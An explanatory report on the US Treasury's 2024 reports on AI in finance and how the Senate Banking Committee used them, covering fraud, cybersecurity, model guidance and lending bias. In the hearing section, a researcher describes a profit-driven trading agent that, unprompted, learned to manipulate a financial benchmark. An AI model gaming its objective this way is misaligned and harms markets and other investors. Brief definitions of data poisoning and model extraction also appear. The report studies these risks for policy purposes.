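# The US Treasury's 2024 reports on AI in finance and their use by the Senate Banking Committee

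## Who oversees AI in American banking, and what the Senate committee had heard before 2024

American banks have used statistical models to approve loans and catch fraud for decades. In 2024 the US Department of the Treasury, the federal government's finance ministry, published three documents on what newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) could mean for banks and other financial firms:

- March 2024: a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, which drew on interviews with industry.
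- June 2024: a request for information (RFI) on AI in financial services. An RFI is a published set of questions by which an agency invites written comments from anyone, without proposing a rule.
- December 2024: a report on the replies to the RFI.

None of these documents binds a bank. Treasury can publish findings and make recommendations, but other agencies have the power to inspect most banks, and only Congress can change the law. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI in finance in September 2023, before Treasury took up the subject.

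### Who does what

Treasury mostly coordinates and reports. It brings agencies and firms together, and it is the lead department for the financial sector's cybersecurity. That role grew in 2026, when an executive order put Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. A commentary in the National Law Review welcomed the choice of Treasury.

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. It is formally a bureau of Treasury, but it runs its own examinations. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. State agencies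 also supervise state-chartered banks, which make up about 79% of all US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That figure is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and most of the very largest banks hold national charters. A separate agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), enforces consumer law in lending.

Agencies supervise banks largely through examinations, in which their staff read a bank's files, question its managers and criticise shortcomings. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine examination. The questions cover governance, outside suppliers and "kill switches" for turning a system off.

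The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, monitors risks to the whole financial system. For example, if many banks relied on the same AI supplier, each might look safe to its own examiner even though one failure at the supplier could affect them all.

The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs writes banking bills and questions officials in hearings and letters. The committee cannot on its own order a bank or a regulator to do anything, because a bill needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president. In 2023 it had 23 members, twelve on the Democratic side and eleven Republicans.

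### The terms these bodies use

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio, video or code, such as a draft reply to a customer's complaint. Older AI models score or classify, for example by assigning a customer a credit score.

Explainability is the ability to give a consistent reason for a model's output. Lenders need it because the law requires them to tell rejected applicants why, so a bank must be able to trace a refusal to a reason such as a short credit history or high existing debts.

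Model risk management is the testing, documentation and monitoring that bank supervisors expect for models used in decisions. For example, before a bank uses a new model to set credit-card limits, employees who did not build it compare its predictions with past defaults. They repeat the comparison after launch.

Third-party risk is the risk a bank takes on by relying on outside suppliers of software, data or AI. Many smaller banks rent their basic account and transaction systems from a company called a core provider. If the core provider adds an AI fraud filter that blocks genuine payments, the bank must answer to customers for a system it may not be able to inspect.

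The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. A bank planning a customer chatbot could use it to name a responsible executive, work out whom a wrong answer might hurt, count the wrong answers in testing and decide when to shut the chatbot down.

### The model guidance of 2011 and its replacement

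When Treasury wrote its 2024 reports, the agencies' main guidance on models was a text that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued in April 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes its 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. In the 2024 documents, "model risk guidance" therefore means the 2011 text.

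The new guidance is looser and narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They call it unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as starting a payment, with some independence) because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not a chatbot. The 2011 text made no such exclusion. The OCC added that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

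On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled that gap for the banks it supervises by publishing a framework for examiners. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", a term the OCC, citing a recent executive order, uses for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, and one main principle: controls should get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework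 creates no new requirements but gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask. State regulators' umbrella group had published its own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI in September 2026, as Pape reported.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden ordered the March 2024 report in Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. One sentence of the order gave the Treasury Secretary 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue a public report on best practices for managing "AI-specific cybersecurity risks" at financial institutions (Federal Register, 2023). That sentence did not cover lending, discrimination or competition, which accounts for the March report's narrow subject.

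The sentence appeared among instructions about critical infrastructure, some of which went further. Agencies with authority over that infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might expose it to breakdowns or attacks, and had to repeat the assessment every year. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. Biden only encouraged independent regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, to consider doing the same, so making the guidelines binding on banks depended on agencies he had not ordered to act.

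President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The White House (2025) reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House that March. Treasury had published all three documents before the revocation, but the revocation removed the presidential instructions that might have turned voluntary guidance into something firmer.

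### The hearing of 20 September 2023

The committee held its hearing forty days before Biden signed the order. The hearing lasted 85 minutes, and its official record is the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025). Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the hearing. Tim Scott of South Carolina was the ranking member, the minority party's senior member on the committee, but he gave his place that day to Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

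Brown opened by warning that social media had fed the run on Silicon Valley Bank that spring and that AI could change the financial system more than social media had. "We cannot sleepwalk into a major transformation of our economy," he told the committee. He feared that lending models would repeat old discrimination against Black and Latino borrowers while appearing impartial, that generative AI would make it unclear who is accountable for a decision, and that criminals would use faked voices to get past banks' voice checks. He wanted existing financial rules to apply to AI as a minimum, new laws wherever those rules fell short, and rigorous testing of models before anyone used them on the public. In his prepared text, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2023), Brown wrote that Congress "may need to go further" against fraud, but he dropped the "may" when he spoke.

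Rounds argued for the Republicans that banks had used AI for decades under other names, and that financial regulation was already largely neutral about technology because it is based on outcomes. A lender has to obey fair-lending law whether a person or a program makes the decision. He asked regulators to let Congress act first and to "resist the urge to over-regulate". He cited a proposal on predictive data analytics from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, as an example of what to avoid, because he thought it would harm uses of the technology that already worked. He added that halting progress was also dangerous while China pressed on. Katie Britt of Alabama also warned against overregulation and described the governance of AI at banks and insurers as a model for other industries.

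The two sides were closer on lending. Rounds said lending algorithms "cannot simply exist in a black box" and that human control was necessary. He also named explainability in credit decisions as an area where Congress might have a role. *Senators debate use of AI in financial services* (2023), a contemporary summary in the bankers' trade association's ABA Banking Journal, described Republicans as focusing on cybersecurity and overregulation and omitted these remarks.

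None of the three witnesses was a serving official. Melissa Koide, a former Treasury official who ran the nonprofit FinRegLab, gave the most direct evidence on lending. FinRegLab, which tests financial technology, had evaluated tools designed to explain machine-learning credit models after the fact. Some reliably identified the factors that mattered most to a prediction, but no tool worked in every case, and the results depended on people who understood the model and its data. FinRegLab also found that automated searches could find alternative models with smaller gaps between demographic groups than traditional fair-lending methods produced. These results came from supervised machine learning, in which people train a model on past examples with known outcomes. Koide cautioned that they did not extend to generative AI, which financial firms were trying out mainly on internal reports and code.

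She advised reviewing whether risk-management and consumer rules should apply more evenly to nonbank lenders, agreeing on a common framework for good AI practice, updating data-protection law and funding public research. She also stressed the importance of data. About 50 million American adults lack the records that conventional credit scoring needs, and FinRegLab's earlier work suggested that data on money moving in and out of a bank account could be used instead.

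Daniel Gorfine, a consultant and former chief innovation officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, thought the existing rules were mostly sound. He urged the committee to compare a new model with the "highly imperfect status quo" it would replace, so that regulators would consider its improvements as well as its risks. He said regulators should clarify their current guidance and encourage technical standards, if necessary with safe harbours (legal protection for firms that follow the standards). He also wanted Congress to pass a national data-privacy law. Beyond that, he thought regulators should intervene only once they had identified an actual risk, because broad rules would burden small firms and community banks most.

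Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, disagreed with him on timing. He said the areas of danger were already reasonably clear, and waiting for harm could mean acting too late. As an example, he described a program his group had trained to trade by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. Without being instructed to, it found a way to manipulate a financial benchmark. It made trades that pushed up the price used as the benchmark, taking a loss on them in order to make a larger gain on something else whose value depended on that price. Much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent, so it is unclear whether anyone would be liable. Wellman called this an "AI loophole". Gorfine replied that a developer who deliberately avoided building in controls would look reckless, and that recklessness might come close to meeting the legal standard, though he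 had not researched the point. For models that affect consumers, such as those used in tenant screening, Wellman recommended that outsiders certify them beforehand or audit them afterwards.

The sharpest exchange was about fairness. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Wellman whether, if an AI model predicted repayment better than anything else available, government should be able to reject it because too few people of some group got loans. Wellman answered that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one, and Kennedy accused him of wanting quotas. The legal doctrine behind the question, disparate impact, is narrower than it sounded in the exchange. Koide explained it in written answers that the Senate Banking Committee printed with the record. It bars a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group unless the practice meets a legitimate business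 need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet just as well. Predicting default is such a need, and the doctrine does not require loans to people who cannot repay.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued mainly for enforcing existing laws. She cited a study of mortgage approval algorithms in which lenders in 2019 were 80 percent more likely to turn down Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Koide agreed that a lender is legally responsible for a discriminatory result even when an algorithm produced it. Warren concluded that consumer-protection law contains no exception for AI, and praised the CFPB for saying so.

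Republicans won the Senate majority in the November 2024 election, and Brown lost his seat. In January 2025, Scott became the committee's chairman and Warren its ranking member.

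## Interviews with industry: the March 2024 cybersecurity report

On 27 March 2024, one day before the deadline, Treasury published the report required by Executive Order 14110. U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) covers how financial firms use AI to defend against hackers and fraudsters, how these criminals use AI in their attacks, and what firms could do about it. The order required Treasury to cover only cybersecurity, but Treasury added fraud because criminals increasingly commit it through gaps in a firm's cybersecurity.

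### How Treasury gathered its evidence

Treasury held 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023, and an annex names the participants. They include very large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, technology suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, trade associations, consultancies, and the core providers FIS and Fiserv. The annex also lists four small banks and one credit union, but no consumer groups. Two government bodies, NIST and Treasury's financial-crimes bureau (FinCEN), took part, as did FinRegLab, whose head had testified to the Senate committee in September 2023.

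The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body that works with government on security, also held its own discussions in autumn 2023 to inform Treasury's study. It turned them into a paper, which Treasury printed as an annex.

These interviews are good evidence of what worries the people who defend banks and what they do about it. They are weaker evidence of how common a practice is, because Treasury did not draw a random sample, it mostly reported answers as coming from "many", "most" or "some" participants, and the participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. They also cannot show whether a practice reduces losses.

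The U.S. Treasury acknowledged these limits, describing its observations as the participants' perceptions and not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage". It left out consumer protection, discrimination and financial stability, and took no position on whether regulation had gaps. It added in a press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report* (2024), that the report neither endorsed nor discouraged the use of AI.

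### Criminals who use AI, and attacks on AI itself

Banks told Treasury that they had used machine learning against fraud for more than a decade. Some had also used AI for several years to spot intruders. Older security tools look for the "signature" of a known malicious program, while AI tools can flag unusual behaviour that matches no known signature. Banks were more cautious about generative AI, which they found expensive and hard to validate. Many started with low-risk uses, such as coding assistants.

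Criminals have the same technology. Treasury described several ways they could use it:

- Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over a password or money. Language models can write more convincing messages and tailor them to a wealthy customer's social media posts.
- Malware. Generative AI can help produce new variants of a malicious program, and a slightly changed program is more likely to get past a signature check.
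- Discovery of flaws. The tools that developers use to find weaknesses in their own software also work for attackers, who may then exploit a flaw before the bank can fix it.
- Disinformation, which criminals can spread alongside an attack to make it more effective.
- Impersonation, through faked voices, faked video or imitations of the way a customer types.

Impersonation was a chief concern of the financial firms, most of which said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved this kind of deception. In 2024 fraudsters posing as a company's chief financial officer reportedly tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million. In an earlier case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice and obtained nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary. Treasury concluded that even a live video call with a known client might no longer be enough to verify identity.

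The other group of threats consists of attacks on a bank's own AI systems:

- Data poisoning: an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, or the model itself. For example, someone who slips abusive language into a chatbot's training conversations could teach it to insult customers.
- Data leakage: an attacker queries a model in order to recover confidential information from it.
- Evasion: an attacker designs an input to get a particular output, such as a fraudulent payment that a fraud filter scores as normal.
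- Model extraction: an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a working copy.

Only a few of the interviewed institutions had started to examine attacks unique to AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about how often such attacks happen.

The report's fraud figures also need care. Treasury cited a Wakefield Research survey, commissioned by Deduce, a company that sells tools for detecting "synthetic" customers, fake people whom fraudsters create by combining details of several real ones. In the survey, 87% of the companies questioned had extended credit to such customers. The researchers reported that this fraud had grown 17% over two years but could not tie the growth to AI. Treasury's introduction also put the cost of synthetic identity fraud at more than $6 billion a year, although a later chapter attributes a $6 billion figure to one firm's estimate for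 2016. The figure for the average cost of a data breach, $4.45 million, came from IBM, which sells security products and was one of the interviewees.

FinCEN has no such commercial interest, but its figures do not isolate AI either. It found that about 42% of the 3.8 million reports that financial firms filed under anti-money-laundering law in 2021 were related to identity. Those reports covered $212 billion of activity, which is not a measure of losses, and they predate ChatGPT.

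### Why fraud could move to small banks

One firm told Treasury that it had about 400 employees working on AI systems to prevent fraud. A large firm had trained models entirely on its own records and estimated that the models had cut fraud by 50%. Small banks reported that they lacked the staff and expertise to build such models and relied solely on outside suppliers and core providers. Some had trouble getting their own data back from their core providers.

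Anti-fraud models are trained on past frauds, so hiring more programmers would not close this gap. A bank with tens of millions of customers has seen many frauds, but a small-town bank may not have seen enough to train a model at all. Small banks could in principle use a shared pool of cases. Financial firms have exchanged information about cyberattacks through an industry centre since 1999, but the U.S. Treasury found no equivalent clearinghouse for fraud data, and little sharing of it outside certain efforts in banking.

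Treasury expected fraud to shift towards smaller institutions as the large ones improved their defences, because a fraudster who can't get past a large bank's model is likely to try somewhere easier. Several interviewees went further and warned that customers and business might consolidate at the larger banks.

This is a plausible prediction, but Treasury had no figures showing that fraud had moved. The 50% reduction is one unnamed firm's estimate, given without a starting level or period. Testing the prediction properly would require fraud data from many banks, which the firms were not sharing.

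Treasury saw several possible sources of help. The American Bankers Association (ABA) was designing an exchange for fraud information, particularly for small institutions. FinCEN and the core providers might be well placed to support small banks. The government could also contribute its own historical fraud reports, with safeguards because transaction records are private. Industry representatives acknowledged that past fraud cases may over-represent some demographic groups, in which case a model trained on those cases would learn the bias.

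### The best practices

Treasury based its best practices largely on what the interviewed firms said they were already doing. Its general advice was to manage AI within a bank's existing risk system, which usually has three layers: the business unit that uses a tool, a separate risk department and the auditors. A bank should list the risks of each AI system, match them to its existing controls and fill the gaps. Legal, compliance and data staff should take part as well as technologists. Several firms had written their own AI risk frameworks, drawing on NIST's.

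Some of the advice was more specific:

- Keep an inventory of data, so that the bank knows where it comes from and which systems use it. Some banks had put one executive in charge of this.
- Ask suppliers whether their products contain AI, whose models they use, what happens to the bank's data and whether they will give notice of changes.
- Rely less on voice recognition and on codes sent by text message. Passkeys and physical security devices give better assurance but cost more.
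- Do not use generative AI where the bank needs a high level of explainability.
- Protect training and test data as carefully as live customer data. If staff may not paste customer details into a search engine, they should not paste them into a chatbot.

Little of this is specific to AI. Treasury thought that ordinary security practices applied closely to AI systems, and many of the experts it interviewed agreed. In *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024), the law firm Debevoise advised clients to adopt the practices to prepare for further regulation. The federal banking agencies' 2026 guidance on models was less strict than that advice implied.

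### The ten next steps and what came of them

Treasury ended the report with ten next steps for itself, other agencies and industry. On 18 February 2026, it announced the end of a public-private project that had produced six resources on AI in finance. The resources came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, which brought together the FSSCC and a committee of federal and state regulators.

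Treasury released the first two resources the next day, in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. It had promised all six by the end of February, but the last four appeared only in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). Six of the ten next steps have a counterpart among these resources.

| Next step | What Treasury planned in March 2024 | Counterpart among the six resources of 2026 |
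|---|---|---|
| Common lexicon | Write one with regulators and industry | AI Lexicon |
| Capability gap between large and small firms | Bring together core providers, industry, regulators and consumer advocates | None |
| Fraud data | Improve the sharing of Treasury's own fraud data | Guidance on AI-enabled fraud |
| Regulatory coordination | Map existing and expected rules | None |
| Finance version of the NIST framework | Help NIST set up a working group for finance | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework |
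| Data supply chains and "nutrition labels" | Decide with other agencies whether to take the idea further | Guide to data nutrition labels |
| Explainability | Study "black box" AI in cybersecurity and fraud | Paper on explainability, mainly of generative AI |
| Shortage of skills | No commitment of its own | None |
| Digital identity | Monitor new tools and support work on standards | Two papers, one for firms and one for policymakers |
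| International coordination | Continue talks with foreign governments | None |

The finance version of the NIST framework is the most substantial of the six. A bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and its answers determine which controls apply. According to *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, by the consultancy Schneider Downs, a bank at the first stage of adoption has 21 control objectives, rising to 126 at the second, 193 at the third and all 230 at the fourth. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reported that the controls include an inventory of AI systems, checks on suppliers' data practices and a means of shutting down a system that misbehaves. A small bank can use the framework to govern the AI it buys, but the framework does not provide the data or staff that the 2024 interviewees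 lacked.

American Banker described the lexicon as an optional tool that regulators will not use to interpret rules or contracts. In 2024, Treasury hoped that agreed terms would also prevent misunderstandings about the technology. For example, it disliked "hallucination" as a name for a chatbot's false output because the word suggests that the system means what it says.

Interviewees proposed "nutrition labels" for generative AI. Banks wanted suppliers to disclose what data had trained a model, where the data came from and what would happen to anything the bank typed in. The 2026 guide recommends a structured way to evaluate data quality, which a video demonstrates, but suppliers can still withhold the information the banks wanted.

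On fraud, the resource addresses the problem less directly. The 2024 report identified a shortage of shared data. The 2026 paper describes types of AI fraud, staff training, responses to deepfakes and ways for the sector to work together. This guidance may help, but a small bank cannot train a model on it.

Both identity papers concern impersonation and similar fraud. More than 130 experts contributed to them, according to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*. The paper for policymakers lists 20 actions, including updated identity rules that would make banks more comfortable with passkeys and mobile driver's licences. A working group that the ABA co-chaired requested these actions, and Treasury did not request them in 2024.

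It is less clear how much credit the 2024 report deserves for this. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* credited President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and did not mention the earlier report. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) also traced the group to the Action Plan. But IT Brief UK's *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (2026) reported that the identity work took 18 months, which would put its start around autumn 2024, under President Biden. The later work's subjects also match the 2024 report's too closely for coincidence, down to the phrase "nutrition label". The work probably began under Biden, and the Trump administration finished it and credited its own plan.

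Industry had a large part in both stages. The ABA and the bank PNC gave interviews in 2024 and were co-authors in 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-wrote the finance framework. It has since recommended that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, list the framework beside NIST's in the Board's guidance on AI.

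### Did the interviewees need new rules?

According to the US Treasury, all 42 organizations it interviewed said that existing US financial regulation allowed "prudent innovation". Most of them were regulated firms, their suppliers or their trade associations. Such firms are best placed to judge whether the rules stop them from launching a product, but less well placed to judge whether the rules protect customers. Treasury interviewed no group that represents customers. The finding also concerns only whether the rules leave room for new technology, and rules that do so can still have gaps.

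Some interviewees worried that state, federal and foreign regulators would each write different rules for AI. Several thought that small institutions might benefit from more detailed guidance, while larger ones generally preferred flexibility. In a paper annexed to the report, the FSSCC complained that regulatory uncertainty could slow the adoption of new tools even when a bank had effective controls. It asked regulators to set clear objectives and leave the methods to firms. Treasury did not adopt the industry's request as a recommendation.

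In September 2026, some state attorneys general expressed a very different view, warning Congress that AI threatened the financial system and asking it to act (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### The attackers' head start, two years on

Treasury expected criminals with new AI tools to have the advantage "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. Many interviewees thought the effect of AI-written code would at first be limited to less sophisticated malware. Many also believed that banks could manage most of the risks in the same way as other IT risks.

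By spring 2026 the technology had gone well beyond simple malware. A new model from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Mythos, could identify and exploit flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers, and it found thousands of them. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large Wall Street banks to an unscheduled meeting about the model, according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. On 3 May a television interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about criminals using AI to hack their bank accounts. "You should," he replied. He called the model a "step change" and expected other companies to match it.

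In 2024 Treasury correctly identified the danger that AI could find flaws faster than banks could fix them, but it was less accurate about who would benefit first. Anthropic had the capability before criminals did, and in May 2026 only selected companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple, had access to its model. That gave defenders a head start that would last only until attackers obtained something similar. The episode shows what a model can do, but it isn't evidence that anyone successfully attacked a bank.

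The belief that banks could treat AI risks like other IT risks has held up in part. Banks still respond to software flaws by fixing them, but they have less time to do it. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to speed up their fixes, while US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. In September Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, urged bank boards and managers to actively help prevent cyberattacks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she also wanted supervisors to adjust their oversight to a bank's size and complexity. That would spare small banks some work, but attackers will not go easier on them.

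Officials were also worried about threats to the systems that carry payments between banks, which the 2024 report had left out. Mueller (2026) found in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about these systems helped prompt Bessent's concern. Banks feared an outage that would leave them struggling to send money. Such an outage could hit many banks at once, however well each had followed Treasury's best practices, so it is as much a matter of financial stability as of cybersecurity.

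Sharing information also remains difficult. The Trump administration set up a hub called Gold Eagle, where banks can report software flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026).

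## Written comments: the June 2024 request and the December 2024 report

Three months after its cybersecurity report, Treasury took up the subjects that report had left out, including lending, consumer protection and competition. This time it invited anyone to write in, rather than choosing whom to interview. It announced the RFI on 6 June 2024, the day that FSOC and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, opened a conference on AI and financial stability. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told the conference federal regulators were not "seeking to reinvent the wheel", although AI raised new issues. Treasury published the request in the Federal Register on 12 June and accepted comments until 12 August.

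### The questions and who answered them

The U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 19 numbered questions, many with several parts. The first four are about how firms use AI and whether small firms have trouble getting it. Questions 5 to 17 cover benefits and risks. Question 18 is about what Treasury and others should do, and question 19 is about whether differences between jurisdictions' rules cause problems.

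Treasury used federal law's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. It interpreted this broadly enough to cover models that find statistical relationships as well as chatbots. Some commenters objected that AI rules with such a definition would apply to ordinary statistics. The range of firms was just as broad and included banks, credit unions, insurers, financial technology companies, asset managers, brokers and money transmitters.

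Treasury received 103 letters and reported on them that December in *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024). Industry respondents included the American Bankers Association (2024), writing jointly with 21 state associations; the securities industry's SIFMA (2024); and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). A group of 25 consumer, worker and racial-justice organizations signed the AFR Coalition's (2024) letter. FinRegLab (2024) and a federal regulator, the CFPB (2024), also replied, and members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote two days after the deadline.

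Senders chose whether to reply, so the letters show the range of positions but not how common each one is. A trade association with staff lawyers is much more likely to reply than a small credit union or a rejected borrower. A letter may also represent a single company or 22 associations. As in March, Treasury mostly referred to "some" or "many" respondents, and these included people who had spoken directly to its staff as well as those who had written. Treasury also published the letters, so a bank had little reason to describe a model that had failed.

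### How much firms were using AI

Commenters reported that financial firms used older kinds of AI in almost every part of their business. Generative AI was at an earlier stage, and firms were trying it mainly on tasks such as compliance, coding and extracting information from documents.

Treasury gave two figures for generative AI, both of which commenters had taken from surveys. The first was that 78% of financial firms were implementing it for at least one use. This came from an IBM survey of 600 bank executives worldwide, so it covers only banks, and not specifically American ones. A bank with a single coding assistant would count towards the 78%, so the figure is compatible with cautious early use. Only 8% of the executives reported a more systematic, enterprise-wide approach.

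The second figure comes from a 2023 survey that the U.S. Treasury attributed to the Institute of International Finance, a global industry association. Of the 65 firms surveyed, 86% expected generative AI to bring a significant or moderate increase in the number of models they had.

### Six groups of risks

Treasury sorted the risks that commenters raised into six groups:

- Data privacy, security and quality. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, a bank can share some customer data with outside companies unless the customer opts out. Several commenters wanted banks to need the customer's consent first. Others thought the Act was sufficient and worried about having to remove data from models they had already trained.
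- Bias, explainability and hallucinations. Some commenters doubted that firms had adequate controls against these problems. Others warned that remedies such as curating the training data could be expensive and achieve little.
- Harm to consumers. Some banks were reluctant to let language models talk to customers because they might be liable for wrong answers. Commenters' proposals ranged from telling customers about the AI to requiring a regulator's approval before launch.
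- Concentration. Besides the danger of many firms relying on one supplier, commenters worried that firms with similar models might make the same trades at the same time. Some commenters suggested gradual launches and "circuit breakers" to limit the damage from a misbehaving system.
- Third parties. A small bank may be unable to make a supplier accept its standards, and changing supplier can be expensive. Several commenters liked the idea of nutrition labels for AI. Others proposed official certification, but one warned that a licensing requirement could leave even fewer suppliers.
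- Illicit finance. Commenters repeated many of the March interviewees' warnings about deepfakes and phishing, and recommended stronger digital identity checks.

Most of this is opinion, but some of it can be compared with regulators' records. One commenter complained that imprecise AI for spotting suspicious activity had led banks to close accounts improperly, with no process for appeal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2022, the CFPB had acted against a large bank whose automated fraud system unlawfully froze accounts. This single case shows that the problem was real, but not that it was growing, as the commenter believed.

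### A worked example: one lending model

An invented example shows how bias, explanation and the search for a fairer model are related. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans and tests it on 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups. The model has data on where people shop but not on their race. Shops differ between neighbourhoods, and the lender used to avoid some neighbourhoods. The model approves 600 people from the first group and 420 from the second.

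The lender must tell each rejected applicant the main reasons. Under the CFPB's September 2023 guidance, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to add details such as the type of goods. The American Bankers Association complained that this conflicted with the CFPB's official commentary, which lets a lender cite a reason such as "age of collateral" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's position was that a lender may not use a model for the decision if it is so opaque that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons.

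The lender then looks for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap in approvals between the groups. Suppose the lender replaces the shopping data with rent payment records, and the new model predicts defaults just as well while approving 590 people from the first group and 510 from the second. The gap would fall from 180 to 80, and the lender would struggle to justify keeping the old model.

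The choice is harder if the new model predicts defaults slightly less well. Commenters who supported searching for less discriminatory models asked regulators what such a model would look like and which measures to use. Treasury suggested that regulators could clarify this, but did not answer the questions itself. Some lenders also do not collect data on race, so they cannot easily measure the gap. If a bank buys its model, the supplier may refuse to reveal the inputs, or to vouch for the model's predictions after the bank removes an input.

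Better models may reduce discrimination without ending it. In the RFI, the U.S. Treasury cited research by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who found smaller racial disparities in interest rates at financial technology lenders. These lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers 0.079 percentage points more than otherwise equivalent borrowers, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan.

This example follows the rules as they stood in 2024. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule amending its equal credit regulations.

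### What commenters wanted and what Treasury recommended

Treasury listed the commenters' proposals under the heading "Key Recommendations", which makes them easy to mistake for its own. Many commenters supported six actions by government:

- Align the definitions of AI that apply to finance.
- Consider clarifying the standards for data privacy, security and quality.
- Consider expanding consumer protections.
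- Consider clarifying how all firms can comply with existing consumer law, and give them guidance on checking their AI systems.
- Strengthen existing regulatory frameworks and develop consistent federal standards, to reduce the risks from conflicting state laws.
- Work with industry and other governments to share information and monitor concentration.

Treasury's own five recommendations appear at the end of the report:

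1. Governments, regulators and industry should continue to work together, at home and abroad, on consistent and robust standards for AI in finance.
2. Treasury and others should analyse any gaps in regulation further and look for ways to address harm to consumers.
3. Financial regulators should continue to coordinate on possible improvements to risk-management frameworks and clarify what they expect of firms. For example, they could explain how the NIST framework fits with bank supervision.
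4. Industry and government should share more information about AI in order to develop data standards, spread good practice and understand new technology.
5. Firms should check their uses of AI against existing law before launch, and check again periodically.

Most of these recommendations continue work already under way, and the fifth largely restates a duty firms already had. Treasury did not ask Congress to override state AI laws, although many commenters wanted consistent federal standards. Its most concrete request, for more power over suppliers, was in the details of the second recommendation. Treasury published the report only weeks before a new administration took office, so it had little time to act on any of the recommendations.

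### Uniform rules or stronger protection

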